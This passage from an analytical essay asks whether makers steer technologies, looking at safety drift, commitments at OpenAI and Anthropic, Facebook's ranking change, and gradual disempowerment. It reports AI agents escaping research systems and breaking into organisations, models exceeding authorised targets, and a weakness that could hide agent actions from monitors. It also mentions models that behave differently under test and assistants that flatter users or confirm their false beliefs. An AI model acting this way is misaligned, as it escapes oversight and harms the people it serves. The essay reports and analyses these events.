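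The history therefore supports Mokyr's more careful claim over the claim that a technology stops improving until someone understands it. Newcomen's engine drew on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure and vacuums, and Watt knew that reheating a cold cylinder wasted steam. That limited knowledge was enough for a long series of improvements to one kind of engine, and broader knowledge helped Diesel see that another kind was worth building. Neither level of knowledge gave engineers much control over the technology's wider direction. Newcomen wanted to drain mines, but by 1830 steam engines were pulling passenger trains between Liverpool and Manchester.

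### Where the comparisons with AI stop

People in all these fields could change a technology greatly by measuring results and keeping what worked. They did badly where they didn't measure, as with cows' fertility, the safety of unborn babies, and hens' effects on their neighbours. Understanding mattered most when they had to decide what to measure, or when they wanted something different rather than a better version of what they had. This supports the view that makers can steer a technology without fully explaining it, but it gives little reason to expect success from makers who test only what is easy to test.

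The wheel is a poor guide to AI for two reasons. Its score measured exactly what the students wanted, whereas AI developers train on proxies for what they want. The wheel also could not roll differently when it was being timed, whereas AI models sometimes recognise a test and could behave differently during it.

Breeding is a closer comparison, since it also changes many hidden parts to improve a few visible traits. But breeders can estimate genetic correlations between traits from records of related animals before they select, and USDA publishes these correlations for 24 traits and composites. AI developers have nothing comparable for most behaviours, so they were surprised when training a model to write flawed code also led it to make threats. Cole and Null put the time between generations of American Holsteins at 2.2 years in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, which allows about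 seven generations since 2009. An AI company may release that many models in two years. It can therefore correct a fault much sooner than a breeder can, but a small loss that nobody measures can also build up much faster.

Drug trials resemble the tests that AI companies run before release, but the results of a drug trial stay valid for longer. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1988, so the results of ISIS-2 still apply. A chatbot's maker may replace the model before anyone could finish a trial of its effects on users. Medicine also has regulators who can refuse a product when the evidence is weak, as Kelsey did, whereas AI companies mostly judge their own tests.

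Steam engineers understood more than their lack of theory suggests. They had designed every valve and piston, knew what each was for and could take a broken engine apart. Nobody designed the parts of a neural network in that sense. Steam engines also had no part in designing later engines, and cattle did not choose which animals were bred, but AI models already write some of the examples and give some of the scores that their successors learn from.

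## Whether makers' intentions survive commercial pressure

American dairy breeders neglected fertility for decades, partly because their index gave it no weight. AI companies have stated their aims much more fully than breeders did, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted AI to be safe and to benefit everyone. But these companies also need enormous sums from investors and customers, who want something in return. A company may openly give up an aim that costs too much. It may also keep believing in the aim while its daily practice moves away from it, a pattern that researchers of industrial accidents have described in detail.

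### How practice moves towards the edge of safety

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) traced the accident to decisions in separate parts of the business. In his account, some managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge and others had put crews under time pressure, while the ferry carried too many passengers and overloaded lorries. People were trying to save money or time in their own jobs, and none of them could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's.

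Rasmussen pictured the ways an organisation could work as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third accidents happen. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But because managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, these variations gradually move the organisation towards the edge where accidents happen, even if nobody wants less safety.

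Extra safeguards can hide a decline in safety. Suppose that staff make ten dangerous mistakes a year, and that three independent checks each catch 90% of them. One mistake in 1,000 gets through, causing about one accident a century. If staff stop doing one check, the rate rises to about one a decade. The company would still have a 74% chance of going three years without an accident, and its managers could cite that record as proof that the check was unnecessary.

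The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that an organisation can also come to accept a danger it knows about. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had warned about launching in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argues that managers at NASA, the American space agency, made a disastrous mistake but were not guilty of misconduct, though many people concluded that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

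Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added a heat-resistant putty to protect the seals. The shuttle kept returning despite damage to the seals, so NASA began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", because the engineers' analysis and the successful flights had convinced people it was safe to fly. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster, but if every flight had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would still have happened about 8% of the time.

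Vaughan identified two causes besides the launch schedule, according to a summary by PSNet (2005), an American government site on patient safety. Groups within NASA kept knowledge to themselves, and staff explained away test results they did not want.

Rasmussen and Vaughan both describe drift and give reasons to treat a company's sincerity as weak evidence about its practice. OpenAI had at least one gap of the kind Rasmussen describes. It admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the work it covers. That gives people a reason to skip monitoring whatever looks safe, although OpenAI does not say that this explains the earlier gap.

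Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to show people where safe operation ends, because they tend to use up any extra safety margin and safety campaigns work only while someone keeps promoting them. This advice is hard for AI developers to follow because they often cannot tell where that limit is.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI's founders tried to keep commercial pressure out. They set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 and wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it created a company that could take investment but remained under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that.

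In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had the formal right to remove him, but they could not keep him out without losing most of the staff.

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The non-profit still appoints the directors and received about 26% of the shares, but the restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits. A first-round investor whose stake grew 300-fold would now keep all of it, whereas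 the old limit would have given two-thirds to the non-profit. The non-profit would, however, also gain from its own shares.

OpenAI said that its mission had not changed and that ordinary shares would help it raise the money the mission required. It may be right, since a non-profit without that money might have had no influence over the most advanced AI. But OpenAI repeatedly chose to loosen its structure when it got in the way of raising capital. The non-profit kept control, but only after public officials became involved, who also obtained a commitment that directors would set aside shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security.

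Some of OpenAI's narrower promises also changed. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team doing that research broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned, and one of them complained that products were taking priority over safety. That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024). The new version seems to cover more computing power, but it also counts any work OpenAI classes as safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise grew or shrank.

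In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that 12 former employees had just intervened in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

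### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that they hoped would take safety more seriously. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

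Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Determinists make the same selection argument, and Anthropic could sincerely believe it. But a company under pressure could also use it to justify continuing. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and a company that fears its rivals will rarely feel far enough ahead.

A promise that depends on what rivals do is weaker than it looks. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and a single release could free the company from its promise. Such promises would be stronger if all five companies made them and could check on one another.

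### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI accepted limits on its research and delays to it for the sake of security. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored this work case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and later reported restarting that run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *pacing our model development* stresses that the company did not pause all research, training or products.

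The break-in prompted much of this. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, because another attack could have brought lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers. The best evidence of a wider concern is its response to Astra, an unreleased model that had not yet caused any harm. After early tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks, OpenAI added monitoring whenever the model used tools. However, OpenAI's policy already called for stronger safeguards at that level of ability, and ignoring it just after a break-in would have been very embarrassing.

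OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in a test based on the break-in, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security improvements made after the July attack were insufficient.

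OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily exploit without its monitors detecting it. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

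The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. They were long enough for some repairs but too short for us to learn much about what the company would do if a problem took a year to solve.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. The day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

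### A model held back, then a new one released

In late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This decision is better evidence of intention than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result, before the model had harmed any customer. But it came within days of the second escape, when another accident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

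OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company set standard prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and advertised a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra had delayed OpenAI's next flagship but had not stopped the company from competing.

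### Anthropic's restraint and the call to slow down together

Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February but paused some work that summer. At the end of August, it wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. As at OpenAI, the pause followed an incident, and the company had its own reasons to prevent another. But the pause also shows that a company can exercise restraint it no longer promises, so written commitments, even when honoured, are an incomplete guide to what a company will do.

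On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes his proposals. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. Leading companies would agree with democratic governments on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The hardest agreement would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

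Altman called the proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed national safety standards but said companies did not have to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk also supported a slowdown. President Trump opposed one, and the American government did not want to lose its lead over China.

A leading company could have selfish reasons to support a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it would protect the company's lead. A sincere company would also propose one if it believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators before anyone else agreed to is more informative about its motives, because it could expose the company's failures to outsiders. But Amodei made that promise days after a resigning Anthropic researcher had accused the company of acting irresponsibly, so Anthropic badly needed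 to restore trust.

OpenAI said that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Delaying the sale could be expensive, but selling soon after two escapes could also have been difficult. If the company would have waited anyway, it gave up little by deciding to delay.

### How to tell intention from self-interest

A public pause after a public accident is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a caring company and a selfish one would probably both pause. Suppose a caring company would pause 90% of the time and a selfish one 80%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the company cares is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Now suppose a company holds back a profitable model when there has been no accident and nobody outside is watching. If a caring company would do that 30% of the time and a selfish one 2%, the same starting odds put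 the chance that it cares at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.02), or 94%.

The most useful evidence would come from decisions that companies expected to stay private. After an accident, evaluators with access to internal records could check whether managers discussed harm to the public or mainly lawsuits and headlines, and whether anyone had already proposed the precautions the company then took. They could also compare serious failures that became public with similar ones that did not. A company that paused only after the public failures was probably protecting its reputation, but if it responded to both in the same way, it cared more about the failures than the publicity. Internal records can also mislead, because people choose their words carefully when they expect others to read them.

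In a follow-up essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. A list of the decisions, with the lost revenue as estimated at the time, would also help outsiders judge which of them is closer to the truth.

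The motive for restraint should also affect when it weakens. Restraint forced by an accident should fade as people forget the accident. A company that restrains itself out of self-interest will probably do less when rules become weaker or a rival catches up. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and cites its summer pause as an example of keeping that promise. The promise would face a harder test if OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, a rival was about to overtake it and nothing had recently gone wrong.

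Makers' intentions matter less when safety is already in their commercial interest. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes because everyone hears about them and passengers can switch to another airline. AI companies have weaker commercial reasons to prevent harm that is hard to trace or that falls on people who are not their customers, so their intentions matter most in those cases.

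### Employees as a separate source of influence

The people who work at AI companies are makers too, and they may want different things than their employers do. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published an open letter about the automation of AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it. The number of signatories later reached 1,171. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so some had a lot of power within their companies.

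The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, in case people need one. This is more cautious than the request to slow AI down that ABC11 describes in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government becomes involved.

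The letter may have influenced the executives. Three weeks later OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its statement about the August pause, and Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But in its statement OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and Astra's abilities, and did not mention the letter. The letter's clearest effect may have been to show employees how many colleagues shared their concerns.

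One resignation drew far more public attention than the letter. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his message got more than 170 million views. Earlier resignations over similar fears, in 2024 and in February 2026, had much less effect, so the summer's accidents probably made people readier to listen. The same article forecasts no new American law before 2027, so any change in the next few months would have to come from the companies.

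As Drago pointed out, AI researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by an investor in AI, quotes an expert's estimate that perhaps only 100 people knew how to build one of the best models, though the author thinks the number has since grown. The essay also notes that executives control the budgets and that companies can replace people who resign. The staff who brought Altman back in 2023 showed how powerful employees can be when they act together, but they used that power against a board whose job was to put the mission before profit. Many of those employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company's success.

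Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, people who left could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said in 2024 that this would no longer happen. But in the autumn of 2026 the company dismissed three members of its safety and alignment teams, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this, said they had mishandled sensitive information and promised to keep working with outside evaluators. Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three also warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking, which could happen even if OpenAI's explanation is true.

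Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that researchers should organise to bargain as a group. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, because they fear Anthropic will do so first. Organised staff at OpenAI could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. The essay claims that these talks would attract less scrutiny under competition law than talks between the companies. It accepts that a strike over a safety issue unrelated to working conditions would lack the usual legal protection, but expects companies to hesitate to dismiss dozens of top researchers.

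The three dismissals do not refute this, because they involved only a few people, who were not bargaining as a group. But they suggest that safety specialists may have less power than the researchers who make models more capable, since a company can still build its next product after a critic leaves. Employees would also lose bargaining power if AI systems took over much of their research, because a strike would then do less harm to their employer. Those who want a formal say in safety decisions therefore have a reason to seek it while they are still hard to replace.

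## How products that work as intended can produce outcomes nobody intended

An AI company could resist every commercial pressure, build exactly the product it intended and satisfy all its customers, and still contribute to an outcome for society that none of them wanted. One reason is that other people adapt to the product. A job applicant who uses a chatbot to write a better letter gains an advantage, but once every applicant does the same, employers may stop trusting letters. Another is that a product can harm people who neither made nor bought it.

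### Ten firms that automate

Such costs can add up. In an example with invented numbers, ten firms can each automate a task. A firm that does so gains 3 but imposes a cost of 0.5 on each of the ten, including itself. The cost might be lost sales, because the workers the firm lays off used to buy from all ten.

If k of the other firms automate, a firm that joins them ends up with 3 − 0.5(k + 1), and a firm that holds back ends up with −0.5k. Automating is better by 2.5, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each finishes with

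3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2,

although each would have had 0 if none of them had automated. They have not miscalculated. A firm that foresaw the result and held back alone would have −4.5 instead of −2.

Seven of the firms could improve their results by agreeing not to automate. Each would then get −1.5, even if the other three automated. But any one of the seven could raise its own result to 1 by breaking the agreement, so someone has to enforce it. A government could also charge each firm more than 2.5 for automating. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about carbon emissions, which market prices may leave out until a state acts, for instance by taxing them.

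If the cost to each firm were 0.2 instead of 0.5, all ten could automate and each would be better off by 1. The example leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as lower prices. It shows that sensible decisions can add up to a bad result, but whether automation has this effect depends on how large its costs and benefits to others are.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who ran the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations. It would still demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

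The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that users had been commenting and sharing less, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Both motives gave the company a reason to increase interaction between people, but not to make politics angrier.

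Facebook built a measure of meaningful interaction in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on leaked documents, describes how the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and analysed its own data. It gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5 points, and a comment of roughly five words or more 30 points. It then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other, multiplying by 0.3 for strangers. A long comment from a stranger therefore scored 9 points, whether it was kind or insulting.

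Publishers noticed which posts did well. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, a list of things white people say. It had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

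Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. They were in much the same position as the ten firms, since a party that stayed polite would lose attention to its rivals. Many parties, including some that had become much more negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

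Facebook's staff found both benefits and harms. Users considered posts from people close to them more meaningful and trustworthy, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But a researcher studying links to BuzzFeed in November 2018 found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

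Part of the trouble was that the formula used a poor proxy, counting a furious argument as a meaningful conversation. The parties' response was a separate problem that Facebook's tests were badly suited to find. The company had tried the formula on some users before the launch. A trial like this compares people who have the new ranking with people who don't, but both groups see posts by the same publishers and politicians. A party has little reason to rewrite its campaign for a small trial audience it may not know about, so it adapts after the launch, when the change affects everyone.

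Facebook made corrections, but slowly. In spring 2020 it reduced the advantage that its formula gave to civic and health posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, but Zuckerberg did not want to do so if it would noticeably reduce engagement. That autumn, more than two and a half years after the launch, the company planned to stop giving points for the "angry" reaction.

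Facebook disputed the reporting. A spokeswoman told CNN that the new formula was not a "sea change", because the company had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts. Another spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for the company that the Journal had cherry-picked quotations, and that a researcher's proposed fix can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

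These replies are partly persuasive. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reasons of his own to object, and a party that campaigns nastily may be glad to blame an algorithm. One firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could themselves have made people angrier. Outside researchers found a shift in engagement with American parties' posts towards the end of 2018 but could not establish its cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The parties' accounts, which came from several countries, make it likely that the ranking changed how they campaigned, but how much it changed politics is unknown.

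### An experiment on Twitter

Researchers can measure more precisely which existing posts an algorithm selects. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown based on predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet. Because the same people judged both sets, the differences could not come from different kinds of people using different feeds.

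The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt slightly worse about the opposing political side afterwards.

People liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm could therefore succeed by the company's measure while showing people political tweets they would rather not have seen.

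Milli and colleagues tested a possible remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by simulating feeds from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents remained about as common. A platform might do better, since it can choose from millions of tweets and the researchers had only about twenty per person. Still, giving each user what they ask for could lead to a society in which people rarely hear from their opponents.

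The experiment captured a single moment, so it could not show whether writers learn to produce what the algorithm favours, and it did not show lasting harm to readers. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing people's feeds had no significant effect on their political hostility over periods of up to three months. But most users kept their usual feeds, so publishers and parties had the same incentives as before. To measure how writers adapt, a platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries a year before others and compare what people post.

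### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers fear that a similar process could eventually cause people to lose control of society as a whole. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

The argument is that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who can leave. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and wrote most of the books and songs, all three could keep growing while serving people less and less.

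A hospital might replace a doctor with a more accurate diagnostic system, and a ministry might let AI draft regulations because it makes fewer mistakes. Each decision could look sensible, and each system could work exactly as intended. People who disliked the overall direction might turn to the state for protection. But companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, so people who lost power in one area would find it harder to keep it in others.

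Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. Some political scientists argue that a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its experience suggests that institutions can keep serving people after the government comes to need their money less, at least if those institutions already exist.

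### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people might stop earning wages but denies that all of them would lose power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the machines and companies. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems somehow kept. A small number of owners, executives and officials would probably have nearly all the power. The essay guesses that this extreme concentration and a disaster caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AI does what people want.

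That is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it is little comfort to anyone who doesn't own much, and the two outcomes might feel similar to most people.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is less secure than it looks. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work, but in a fully automated economy they would have only the state to fall back on. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the monarchy is a poor precedent for a gradual and peaceful loss of control, because Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II.

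The two sides also disagree about culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people with money will keep control of culture as customers, and that others will copy those who choose books, films and companions that are good for them. Defenders answer that culture shapes what customers want. The Twitter experiment partly supports each side. Users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose lower, so they had not simply come to like whatever it showed them, but they still spent more time on the site.

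People also disagree about whether the most powerful people would coordinate. The essay asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition take away their power, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. In the ten-firm example, firms still have an incentive to automate even when they know the outcome. But those firms choose only once, while governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish those who break an agreement. Defenders respond that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich for life and left AI in charge afterwards, and that each such bargain would put pressure on others to accept one too.

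The essay then gives a version of the argument that its author finds more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Many people choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who care more about the future are less keen to use such systems or start companies that sell them, so they control a shrinking share of the world's resources. This version depends on AI being somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. The essay argues that this state is unlikely to last, because people would also use AI to improve alignment. That seems reasonable if customers want better-aligned AI, but many customers in this scenario prefer assistants that don't tell them the truth.

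### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. He calls them technologically deterministic because they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers unrealistic. People interpret new technologies, organise against them and change what happens next.

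People can also react to a technology that does not exist yet. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives. The open letter that AI companies' staff published in July 2026 was a mild example of this, since its signatories wanted tools for slowing down in case people later needed them.

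This makes a long, unopposed slide less likely, but opposition could still fail. If AI makes workers and taxpayers less necessary, strikes and tax revolts will lose their force, so people will have the most influence early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Opposition also has to produce something lasting. Farrell and colleagues point out that institutions such as libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks came from sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries.

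*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of this work can wait because a slow problem gives people time to understand it. Facebook's experience is a reason for caution. Its staff had evidence of harm within a year of the launch but were still arguing over remedies in 2020, even though only one company had to change one formula.

### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

Most of this debate concerns the future, but researchers have begun to look for early signs in how people use chatbots. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

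An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. The most common severe rating was for potential to create false beliefs, which the tool gave to fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

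In some cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In other cases, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Both the company and the user could count such a conversation as a success, much as OpenAI's trial users had liked the flattering version of ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers in Anthropic-style training, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

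Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the researchers could not tell whether the models caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The tool analyzed only single conversations, which usually did not show whether someone acted on the advice or what happened next. The study therefore mostly reports the potential for disempowerment rather than actual cases. Its results also reveal little about who holds power in society. A person could get honest, careful advice in every conversation and still lose their job to AI, along with the bargaining power that came with it. So the low rate of severe cases is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, and the apparent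 rise is weak evidence for it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who work alone. Those who use AI could win by working faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. More of the economy and culture would then come from work that people value less. Researchers cannot test this with chat records. They would have to compare, for example, town councils that let AI draft their decisions with similar councils that don't, and ask residents a few years later how well their council had served them.

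## Whether makers' early choices last

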